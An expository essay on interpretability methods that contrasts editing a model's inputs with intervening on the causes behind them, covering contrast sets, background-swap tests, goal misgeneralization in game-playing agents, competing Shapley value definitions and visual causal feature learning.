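# Pixel and token edits versus interventions on the causes behind an input

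## From the world to the input to the model's output

A trained machine-learning model takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a letter, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. It usually has far too many parameters for anyone to tell what it responds to by reading them, so researchers often test it by changing a small part of an input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. If the outputs differ, they conclude that the model relies on the part they changed.

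When a tester edits an input and the model's output changes, it can be unclear what the edit changed. For example, a tester might take a photograph of a cow in a pasture and replace the pasture with a beach, leaving the light on the cow as it was. If the model labels the first picture "cow" and fails on the second, the tester could report that the model relies on green texture, on the pasture as a place, or on some fit between an animal and its surroundings. These are different claims about the model. Changing only the name at the top of a job application is the same kind of edit in text.

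The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed a commercial recognition service's labels for cows in familiar and unfamiliar settings. The service recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper compared separate photographs, whereas the tester above edits a single photograph.

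### The chain

Before there is a photograph there is a scene, with a place, an animal and light falling on the animal from some direction. Such variables are latent factors: they help to produce the picture and are not themselves part of it. H stands for the latent factors and h for the values they take on one occasion. Other conditions affect the pixels too, sensor noise for instance, or the exact turn of the cow's head, and u stands for all of those. A rendering process g turns the two into an input, and the model f turns the input into an output:

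x = g(h, u), and then f(x).

For a photograph, g is a camera pointed at a scene. For a video game frame, it is the game engine. For a letter, it is a writer in a situation, which is the loosest case because nobody can write down that g.

The world affects the model's output only through the input x. If two different scenes produce the same pixels, the model returns the same output for both.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, made the corresponding distinction for models that take a list of feature values. They used one symbol for an object's true features and another for the values fed to the algorithm, although the two coincide in ordinary use. Separate symbols let us describe feeding in a value that the object does not have. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. We don't need to know how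 the true features affect one another, as long as the question is only about the algorithm.

### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. It also has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. The equations run only from cause to effect, so changing how well the meat cooks does not change the flame.

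A small model of the cow photograph could look like this, with ℓ for whatever physical process makes the light depend on the place:

- place = u₁
- light = ℓ(place, u₂)
- x = g(place, light, animal, u)
- output = f(x)

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a general version of the image part of this structure. Its "augmented" structural causal model takes an ordinary causal model of the labelled factors in a scene, such as a person's age and hair colour, and adds a function that maps those factors and the remaining background conditions to an image.

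In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) defines setting a variable with the do-operator, which replaces the variable's equation with a constant and keeps every other equation. On a grill with the gas at high, do(flame = low) yields rare meat but leaves the gas at high, because the flame no longer depends on the gas.

For the cow, do(place = beach) means walking the animal to the shore. The equation for light runs again with the new place, and the camera takes a new picture. This is a world intervention. The tester at the screen instead carries out do(x = x′), where x′ is the composite picture. This replaces the third equation, so the place and the light keep their pasture values and only the last equation, the model, receives anything new. This is an input edit. Both are interventions in the full technical sense, and both are valid causal experiments on the model, but an input edit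 acts later in the chain than a world intervention.

Observing inputs is different from both editing them and intervening on their causes. A tester who searches an archive for pictures of cows on beaches also gets whatever tends to accompany the beach, perhaps other breeds, summer light, and tourists' phones instead of a farmer's camera. The archive gives P(output | place = beach), the distribution of outputs among pictures taken at a beach. Walking a cow to the beach and photographing it there gives P(output | do(place = beach)). The two distributions can differ whenever the place shares a common cause with other things that affect the picture.

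The main experiment of Beery and colleagues is an observational comparison. They trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps in the American Southwest, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and tested it at the same locations and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the original locations and 41.04% at the new ones. A new location brings a new background, but it can also bring different lighting and another type of camera. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut both error rates by more than half, but the rate was still much higher at the new locations, at 19.56% against 8.14%. The box still includes some background, so the background may explain part of the remaining gap, but the result suggests that it is not the whole explanation. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether the classifier will work at a new site, but it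 cannot identify which variable caused the extra errors.

A toy example from Janzing and colleagues shows how badly observation can mislead. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The algorithm returns X₁ and ignores X₂. The average output is 1 among cases with X₂ = 1 but 1/2 overall, so X₂ seems to matter. If someone sets X₂ to 1 by hand and lets X₁ vary as it usually does, the average stays at 1/2. The same problem arises if X₁ is grass, X₂ is the outline of a cow, and every cow in an image collection stands on grass. A model that detects only grass will appear to detect cows until someone tests it on images that contain one without the other.

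### Minimal edits as a test method

Testers break up such pairs with minimal edits, the smallest changes to an input that alter the feature or the label they have in mind. (A feature is a property computed from the input, such as "contains grass texture" or "is polite".)

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposed the best-known systematic version, the contrast set, for language tasks. Researchers who know a dataset well make small changes by hand to items from its test set, typically changing the correct answer. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs of similar colour standing face to face. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats", or "two" with "three", makes the sentence false. Another item concerns an astronaut whose career took a normal course once NASA picked her. Replacing "once" with "before"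 reverses the order of events.

Formally, a contrast set for an input x is any sample of inputs x′ within a small distance of x, each with its correct label y′. The inputs are usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. Nobody has a satisfactory measure of distance between sentences, so in practice the experts judge which inputs are close enough. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the attacker changes the input so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not.

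On all ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues tried, the models of the time did worse on the edited items. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and the score on a reading test that involves arithmetic fell from 79.9 to 54.2. A parser got whole sets right only 17.3% of the time when deciding whether a phrase beginning with "with" belonged to the verb or to the noun before it ("demanded talks with great urgency" against "demanded talks with local commanders"). To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered items that others among them had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, though they too lost nearly seven points on one reading dataset. The models tested are long out of date, but Gardner and colleagues pointed out a limit of the method that applies to any model. Because no one can label every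 neighbour of x, the method can show that a model departs from the correct labels near x but not that it agrees with all of them.

The definition of a contrast set refers to inputs, distances between inputs and correct labels, but not to H. The set with the dogs can therefore also include an item in which a different photograph from the web replaces one of the originals. Replacing a photograph changes the input in many more ways than changing a single word does. This hardly matters for checking labels, but it matters when someone explains a failure by naming a cause, for example by writing that the model ignores number. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did describe a similar exercise in causal terms. They asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of a film review without needless changes, and suggested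 thinking of the rewriting as an intervention on a factor behind the text.

With images, testers also combine conflicting cues, such as one animal's outline and another's surface texture, to see which cue the label follows. They also swap backgrounds, much as in the cow example. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a test of a seal detector on 660 composites, made by placing each of 44 seal pictures into 15 environments. The detector failed to detect the seal in 42 of them. Implausible settings such as offices and cities caused virtually none of these failures. Beaches caused the most, at 31.8%, followed by rocks and snow, where the new background sometimes obscured parts of the animal. So at least some of these edits changed the seal's visibility as well as its apparent location, and a count of failures alone would not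 separate the two effects.

### Which goal has an agent learned?

The same question arises for models that act, such as reinforcement learning agents. Training rewards an agent for some outcomes, and researchers want to know what the agent has come to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all fit a successful run. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it.

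When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication. The result is evidence against the goal "get the coin", but it doesn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", because the wall was still at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues noticed this and ran further experiments, which favoured "go right". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the dependence on a particular pair of goals explicit. It calls a change of levels "proxy-distinguishing" for one named proxy if levels that separate the true goal from that proxy are rare in training and common afterwards. Testers therefore need to know which variables their new levels changed in order to know which pair of goals they have tested.

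Even a seemingly simple choice between two features needs careful interpretation. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way), so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a hundred agents in their own mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. The two results need not conflict, because the first test compared only yellow with red and a line with a gem. In the second study, a cross was the most salient feature and black the least, which suggests that the particular colours and shapes used affect the result.

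### What an edit might manipulate

When the tester puts a beach behind the cow, there are four candidates for what the edit manipulates.

- The input. Some pixels have new values, so x has become x′. This is true of every edit, and nobody needs a theory of the scene to establish it.
- A feature of the input. The picture no longer contains grass texture and now contains a line of surf. The tester can change such a feature only by choosing particular pixels, and many other choices would have changed it too.
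- The state of the world that the input depicts. The cow stood in a pasture when the camera fired, and no edit alters that. Pan and Bareinboim assume that the labelled factors of a scene can always be read back from its image. On the composite such a reading would give "beach", which is false of the scene that the cow came from. The edit can at most produce the output that a real move to the beach would have produced.
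- What a reader, human or model, infers from the input. A new name on a job application may lead a reader to guess at the applicant's sex, origin or upbringing, though the application mentions none of them and the tester may have had only one of them in mind.

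## Changing the input and changing the world

Testers often edit a picture to find out what the model would do in a different scene, because editing the picture is much easier than changing the scene itself. The edit only sometimes gives the right answer, and we can work out exactly when it does by tracing the chain from scene to picture to output.

### One formula for both

An editing procedure e, such as "replace the grass with sand and leave the cow's pixels alone", turns an input x into e(x), and the model returns f(e(x)). A world intervention do(H = h′) changes one factor H, such as the place where the picture is taken. If u stands for all the background conditions, including the weather, the rendering process g then produces the picture g(h′, u), and the model returns f(g(h′, u)). Because g covers every step from the place to the picture, the new picture shows the light of the new place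 if the light depends on the place.

Nobody knows u completely, so a world intervention comes with a probability distribution over the inputs it may produce, P(x | do(H = h)). Let Y be the model's output. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(Y | do(H = h)) = Σₓ P(Y | x, do(H = h)) · P(x | do(H = h)).

The next step relies on the assumption that the world affects the output only through x. P(Y | x, do(H = h)) is then just P(Y | do(X = x)), the output when someone feeds in x by hand, and so

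P(Y | do(H = h)) = Σₓ P(Y | do(X = x)) · P(x | do(H = h)).

Anyone who can run the model can measure the factor P(Y | do(X = x)), which describes the model. The other factor, P(x | do(H = h)), describes the world and can't be measured by running the model. A tester who only edits inputs has to get it from another source, such as new photographs, a simulator, or knowledge of how light behaves at the seaside.

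Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) built a measure on the same assumption in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They treat an image as the product of "concepts", such as cars, bicycles or night-time, and some noise. The causal concept effect of a car is the classifier's average output when someone sets the car to "present" minus its average output when someone sets it to "absent". The effect depends on how the car gets into the picture, which they mark by adding g to the symbol for these averages. The car may come from the natural process that fills streets with cars, or someone may paste a fixed picture of a car onto an existing image. Two testers can therefore correctly measure different values for the effect of a car on the same classifier.

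The assumption fails when the world can affect the output other than through x. Suppose the camera also sends its coordinates, and the classifier uses them to rule out unlikely species. Moving the cow then changes the coordinates, but editing the pixels does not. Counting the coordinates as part of x fixes this. The formula is harder to rescue if f itself changes with the place, for example because engineers retrain the classifier on pictures from the new site. For an agent, whose actions influence what it receives next, x has to be the whole sequence of inputs. Y also has to be the model's output, because feeding a different x into a computer would not change an animal's real species or a patient's real illness.

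### When an edit can stand in for a change in the world

The strictest condition is that the edit produces the very input that the changed world would have produced:

e(x) = g(h′, u), with the same u that lay behind x.

Goyal and colleagues used a toy dataset in which each image contained one bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green. They could recolour a bar while keeping its position and width. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough data, a network trained to classify orientation still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring the bars confirmed this, as the measured effect was zero. TCAV, which scores concepts by correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0 on the same network.

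Photographs rarely allow such exactness. For these, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to approximate g and draw pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warned that such a model can learn correlations in its training data and draw cars when asked only for a bicycle. Then e(x) differs from g(h′, u) in a way the tester did not choose.

An edit can also succeed without matching the changed world pixel for pixel. It is enough that

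f(e(x)) = f(g(h′, u)),

that is, that the model returns the same output for both inputs. If a composite gets the shadows wrong and the model does not respond to shadows, the error is harmless. But this condition concerns one particular model, and the same composite can be a good substitute when testing one classifier and a bad one when testing another. Nobody can confirm it from the edited picture alone either. Someone has to produce at least a few inputs by really changing the world, or a simulator's state, and compare the outputs.

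A tester who only wants an average needs less still. Let Q(x) be the share of edited pictures that come out as x. The world intervention and the edit then differ in their average effect by

Σₓ P(Y | do(X = x)) · [P(x | do(H = h′)) − Q(x)].

This difference is zero if the edits produce each input as often as the changed world would, even if no single edited input matches the one the changed world would have produced in that case. It is also zero if the frequencies of individual inputs differ, but each group of inputs that the model treats alike has the same total frequency under both.

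### The cow, with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier's probability for "cow" depends only on the ground and the light. The original photograph shows grass in soft light. If someone walks the cow to the beach and photographs it there, the light will be hard with probability 0.9 (an invented number). If a tester instead edits the original photograph to replace the grass with sand, the light stays soft.

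| Picture | Probability of "cow" | Share after moving the cow | Share after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, soft light | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Sand, hard light | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sand, soft light | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 |

For the world intervention, the formula puts the probability of "cow" at 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76, while the edit gives 0.40. The probability falls by 0.19 when the cow moves and by 0.55 when the tester edits the picture.

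Both numbers are correct. The classifier returns 0.40 for a cow on sand in soft light, so 0.40 is the right figure to report for how it handles that picture. But someone deciding whether to install the classifier at a beach would overestimate the loss almost threefold by relying on the edit.

The edit can also understate the effect of moving the cow. If the classifier instead returns 0.95 for sand in soft light and 0.40 in hard light, the edit shows no effect, while moving the cow lowers the average to about 0.46. A classifier that returned 0.60 for sand in any light would give 0.60 for both the edit and the move, even though the composite and the real photographs would still look different. With the original figures, a tester who knew how often the beach has hard light could relight nine composites in ten and recover the 0.76 average by editing alone.

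The formula does not specify which changes do(place = beach) includes. Goyal and colleagues use a definition in which setting one concept leaves all the others at their old values. They describe this as an important assumption that can fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. Under this definition, if place and light are separate concepts, setting the place to "beach" leaves the light soft and gives 0.40, the same as the edit. The 0.76 comes from a causal model in which the light depends on the place.

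### The case for varying inputs freely

Many explanation methods vary some inputs while holding others fixed, and researchers have argued for years over whether the varied inputs should preserve the relationships between features found in real data. The argument mostly concerns Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount by which the earnings rise when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

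To explain a model, researchers treat its inputs as the team and its output as the earnings. They then need a value v(S) for the output when only the inputs in a set S have "joined". A model cannot run on half an input, so they average over the missing part, and there are two ways to do that:

- The conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages over real cases that share the known values.
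- The marginal expectation, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], keeps the known values and fills in the rest from cases picked without regard to them.

Lundberg and Lee, who popularized the approach in 2017 with their software SHAP, defined v(S) as the conditional expectation. They approximated it with the marginal expectation because the conditional one is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued in five steps that v(S) should be defined as the marginal expectation instead.

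1. The thing to explain is why the algorithm returned f(x) for this input rather than its average output, and how much each input contributed to the difference.
2. The inputs cause the output, whatever causes what outside the computer. A symptom may be an effect of the disease that the software predicts, but the value entered for the symptom is still a cause of the prediction.
3. An object's true features and the algorithm's inputs are separate variables, so a tester can change an input and leave the object as it is.
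4. Entering a different value for one input leaves the other inputs alone. They still take their values from whatever objects come along, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves.
5. The contribution of a set of inputs is therefore the effect of fixing them while the rest vary as usual: E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This is the marginal expectation.

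On this view, the conditional expectation is flawed because it mixes the effect of the known input with the effects of the inputs that usually occur with it.

Their toy algorithm returns X₁ and ignores X₂, which always equals X₁. Its Shapley values depend on whether the expectations are conditional or marginal. With conditional expectations, if X₂ joins first, the average output moves from 1/2 to x₂, which equals x₁, so X₂ gets credit for x₁ − 1/2. If X₁ joins first, X₂ adds nothing. The Shapley value of X₂ is the average of the two, x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both inputs are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. X₁ gets the same value, although the algorithm uses only X₁. With marginal expectations, fixing X₂ leaves the average output at 1/2, so X₂ gets 0 and X₁ gets the whole x₁ − 1/2.

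Shapley values give nothing to a member who adds nothing, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to v. When v comes from conditional expectations, it depends on X₂ even though f does not, so X₂ can receive credit. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) had already noticed that conditional values can give credit to an irrelevant input. They also found these values highly sensitive to sparse data.

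Janzing and colleagues supported the argument with tests on linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, and defined the true contribution of an input as αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). They did 1,000 runs on simulated data and 1,000 on smartphone sensor readings, and marginal values came closer to the true contributions than conditional ones. But for a linear model, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) is the marginal Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. The tests therefore show how far conditional values depart from that standard, but they are not evidence that the standard is right.

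The argument separates inputs from true features, so it doesn't cover changes to the objects themselves. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, contrast it with a variant by Heskes and colleagues that drops the separation, so that setting a feature also changes whatever that feature causes. In the toy algorithm, if the true X₂ causes the true X₁, then changing X₂ in the world changes the output, and X₂ gets x₁/2 − 1/4 again. If X₁ causes X₂, or some third thing causes both, then changing X₂ in the world doesn't change the output, and X₂ gets 0. The algorithm and the data are the same in all these cases, so to work out the effect of a world intervention, unlike that of an input edit, we have to know what causes what.

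### Inputs that never occur

Marginal expectations require running the model on splices, inputs that take some values from one case and the rest from another. If the features depend on each other, many splices could never occur. The 2025 paper on *shapr*, a software package that computes conditional Shapley values, repeats the usual objection that the model never saw such combinations in training and that its output on them has little practical relevance.

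Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) gave the fullest version of this objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Like the chain above, they assume that n features come from a smaller number d of latent variables plus a little noise. The data then lie close to a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and satisfy n − d constraints. Suppose a loan application records the year of application, the year of birth, and the applicant's age on 31 December. Only two of these three features can vary independently, since the age always equals the difference between the years. Splicing two applications will usually break that rule.

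Suppose one program returns the applicant's age and another subtracts the year of birth from the year of application. They agree on every real application, so training data can't distinguish them. Marginal Shapley values give them completely different explanations because the programs disagree on inputs spliced together from different applications. Conditional Shapley values give both the same explanation because they use the model's output only on real data.

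The same freedom lets a developer hide a network's possible use of a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input "sex". The original and retrained networks made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The retrained network's marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while conditional values explained the two networks similarly. An auditor who trusted the marginal value would therefore have cleared a network that behaves almost exactly like the original. The marginal value correctly shows that the retrained network does not respond to the input labelled "sex", but the network can still work out a person's sex from the other inputs, and editing a single entry cannot detect that.

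In another test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each, 1% of them outliers. In a normal case, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that separated the two kinds perfectly and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate. Frye and colleagues attributed this to the model's uncontrolled behaviour on inputs it was never trained for. A simpler explanation is that a splice of readings of 0 with readings of 1 really is an outlier. Even if the detector classifies every splice correctly, the comparison fails because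 an average over splices is no longer an average over normal cases.

Some researchers want to know how the model behaves on strange inputs. In *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020), the tester chooses a set of variables and replaces a feature with a random value that preserves only its relationship to those variables. Choosing no variables gives the marginal approach, and choosing all the remaining features gives the conditional one. König and colleagues accept that preserving fewer relationships takes the model further from its training data, but they argue that it gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which they consider highly desirable for purposes such as safety. For example, if someone might mistype an age, it matters which of the two loan programs is running.

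Analysts may also find the less realistic calculations easier to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a study that included a version of Shapley values in which every missing input comes from its own distribution. The analysts rated this version the clearest, although it breaks even the dependences among the missing inputs and produces more impossible cases.

Whether an input could occur is a separate question from whether a given change in the world would produce it. With the invented numbers above, a cow that walks to the beach ends up in soft light one time in ten, so the composite of a cow on sand in soft light is a possible input. It still gives 0.40 where the move gives 0.76. Conversely, a composite with visible seams around the cow could never come out of a camera, but the seams do no harm if the classifier doesn't respond to them.

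### Keeping only the plausible inputs

Two of the three people who made the case for marginal expectations, Blöbaum and Minorics, later joined Taufiq in proposing a compromise. A tester first marks out a region Z of plausible inputs, for example by training a second classifier to recognise them. The value function is then

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

In practice this means making splices as before, discarding any that fall outside Z, and averaging the model's output over the rest. The model's behavior outside Z therefore cannot affect the result.

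Taufiq and colleagues tested this on a function that returns X₁ and ignores X₂, where the two inputs have a correlation of 0.85. They also built a function that matches the first in a region containing 99.9% of the data but adds 5·X₂ outside it. They counted how often each method gave X₂ more credit than X₁ across 500 data points.

| Value function | Original function | Altered outside the region |
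|---|---|---|
| Interventional (marginal) | never | more than 50% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | not given here |
| Restricted to plausible inputs | 4% | about 10% |

The restricted values are the most stable, but they have some errors on the original function, where the plain marginal values have none. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy, which the size of Z controls. But they judge both columns by the original function. The altered function does use X₂, so someone who wanted to know what it does with unusual inputs would count the marginal values as correct.

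This approach can't separate the features in the toy algorithm with two identical inputs. Its only plausible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a tester sets X₂ to 1 and discards every implausible splice, only cases with X₁ = 1 remain, and the irrelevant X₂ gets an attribution of x₁/2 − 1/4, just as it did under conditional expectations. Restricting inputs to the plausible ones can separate two features only if they differ in some plausible input.

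### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between marginal and conditional expectations according to whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To illustrate the first purpose, they used the example of a bank and trained a model on data from a lending platform to predict whether applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal values, because ranking by conditional values led to changing some features that the model hardly used.

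That is good evidence about which entries on the form affect the prediction, but weaker evidence about what applicants should do, because the researchers changed one entry at a time and held the others fixed. Closing several bank accounts in real life may change other entries too, and the formula for world interventions would have to include those changes.

The example for the data uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a group that rise and fall together, so a ranking by marginal values misses relevant genes that the model didn't use. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. This suits someone looking for genes to test in the laboratory, who does not care which member of a group one model picked.

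Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort such cases by what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes f, marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome, and causally irrelevant if setting it does not change the distribution of the outcome. In the toy algorithm, X₂ is functionally irrelevant, yet anyone who knows X₂ can predict the output perfectly. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as answers to different questions, not competing estimates of one quantity. Marginal expectations describe what the program does when someone changes an entry, while conditional expectations describe what we can infer about the output from an entry, given how the entries occur together in the data. The two agree when the features are independent but can otherwise differ widely, so *Local Additive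 Feature Attribution* (2026) advises anyone who publishes Shapley values to name the value function used.

Neither expectation answers the question of what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world, and conditional values are easy to misread as if they did. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates C in the breakfast and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), with some noise U:

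G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U.

Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, but conditional Shapley values give C a negative relevance, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. The reason is that a large breakfast explains a high reading, and the reading is then weaker evidence of illness. Martin and Haufe correct this by setting the other features instead of observing them, so that the relevance of a feature Xⱼ in the context of a set S becomes

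E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Setting G by hand breaks its link with both breakfast and illness, so C carries no information about Y and its value is zero, while the glucose reading remains relevant. These "causal context" values correct what people conclude about the world from conditional values. They do not address the objection about impossible inputs, because their Y is the illness itself and not the output of a particular model. Computing them requires knowing the causal graph, and each variable must mean the same thing in every case, which is not true of a pixel.

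In the breakfast example, the best possible predictor relies heavily on the carbohydrate entry, yet eating a bigger breakfast does not change its prediction. It gives a probability of diabetes of about σ(0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109)), where G is the glucose reading, C is the carbohydrate intake, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a patient with a reading of 135 and an intake of 60, the probability is 0.69. If a tester changes the intake on the form to 110 and leaves the reading at 135, the probability drops below 0.001. If the patient really eats 50 more, the reading also rises by 20 to 155, the two changes cancel in the formula, and the probability stays at 0.69.

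## Which feature a changed pixel pattern changes

The form in the diabetes example has separate entries for carbohydrates and glucose, so a tester can change either one without changing the other. A photograph has only pixels, with no separate entry for "grass texture" or "elephant skin", and any change to the pixel values affects many features at once.

### Pixels make up features

An image's pixels constitute its features rather than cause them, much as a table's atoms constitute the table, as Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) explain in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. People can change a cause and its effect independently, at least to some extent. For example, a grill browns meat, but a cook can leave the grill off and brown the meat with a blowtorch. Nobody can add a horizontal bar to an image without changing its pixels.

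This makes it unclear how to apply the do-operator, because the feature "contains a horizontal bar" has no causal equation to replace. The pixels determine its value by definition, along with all the image's other features.

Suppose a tester takes a white image of 10 by 10 pixels and blackens the fifth row. The image now contains a horizontal bar, but it also has ten black pixels, a lower average brightness, a black pixel in every column and two long horizontal edges. If a model's output changes, any of these could be the reason. The tester can then try a second image with ten scattered black pixels, one in each column. If the output is the same as for the white image, neither the number of black pixels nor having one in every column can explain the first result, but the long edges still can. Nobody can list every description that fits a given change of pixels, so a tester can rule out only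 the ones somebody has thought of.

### The two bars

Chalupka and colleagues start from the responses to images instead of a list of named features. In their main example, two hidden variables, H₁ and H₂, produce a black-and-white image. Each is on with probability 1/2. If H₁ is on, the image contains a vertical bar at a random position, and if H₂ is on, it contains a horizontal bar. The response is a behaviour T, such as a person's action or the firing of a neuron. T is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar or when H₁ is on, because H₁ also affects T directly. Vertical bars are therefore correlated with T, but drawing one on the image does not affect T.

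The operation man(I = i) replaces the image with i and leaves the hidden variables as they were. It is the same thing as an input edit. Chalupka and colleagues give it its own name because they reserve "do" for interventions on features. Its effect is

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | I = i, H = h) · P(H = h).

Someone who only observes image i should instead weight each case by P(H = h | I = i), because the image is evidence about the hidden variables. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probability of T is 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus another 0.3 if H₁ is on.

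| Bars in the image | Probability of T when someone observes the image | Probability of T when someone puts the image there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The *observational partition* groups images that have the same probability in the middle column, which makes four groups here. The *causal partition* does the same with the last column and makes two. The *visual cause* of T is the variable that records which causal group an image belongs to, which here is the presence of a horizontal bar. The *spurious correlate* distinguishes the observational groups within a causal group, and here it is the presence of a vertical bar. Together they contain all the information in the image about T, but we need only the visual cause to predict how an edit will affect T.

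Whether something is a visual cause depends on which behaviour we ask about. A barometer predicts the weather well, but moving its needle does not change the weather. The needle's position may well be a visual cause of someone packing an umbrella, though.

In the table, each observational group lies entirely inside one causal group. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this holds for almost all ways of filling in the probabilities that give a particular observational partition, so merging some of its groups yields the causal partition and no group has to be split. A researcher can therefore sort images by how well they predict T, run an experiment on one image from each group, and apply the result to the rest of the group. The example needs only four experiments, however many images there are.

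"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range would produce one with probability zero. The bars can still provide an exception. If H₁ adds 0.4 instead of 0.3, T has probability 0.5 given either an image with only a vertical bar or an image with only a horizontal bar. The two images therefore fall into the same observational group, although intervening to show the first gives T a probability of 0.3 and intervening to show the second gives it 0.7. Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally correlated with T, which, taken literally, produces this tie. Exact ties would be rare in practice, but with limited data a near tie looks the same as an exact one.

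The theorem helps less when T is the output of a trained classifier. If the classifier receives only the image, hidden variables can affect T only through the image, so T has the same probabilities whether the image is observed or set by the tester. Each causal group is then the set of images that get the same output, and the visual cause of the output is equivalent to the output itself. The definition is still correct, but it doesn't supply a description such as "contains a horizontal bar". The tester has to find a description that fits all the images in a group and no others.

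### Changing one feature and keeping another

Chalupka and colleagues require an intervention on the visual cause C to produce an image with the new value of C and the old value of the spurious correlate S. An edit that adds a horizontal bar must therefore leave the vertical bars intact. Sometimes no such image exists because both features depend on the same pixels, as when C is the average brightness and S is the presence of certain shapes. Chalupka and colleagues think the problem also occurs outside images, where physical constraints limit interventions even more.

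They also describe a *manipulator function*, which takes an image and a desired causal group and returns the nearest image in that group. In a test on images of bars with a little random noise, they trained a network to do this and repeatedly corrected it with the true responses to its edits. Almost 40% of its edits failed at the start and about 6% after twenty rounds. By then it added and removed horizontal bars and ignored the vertical ones.

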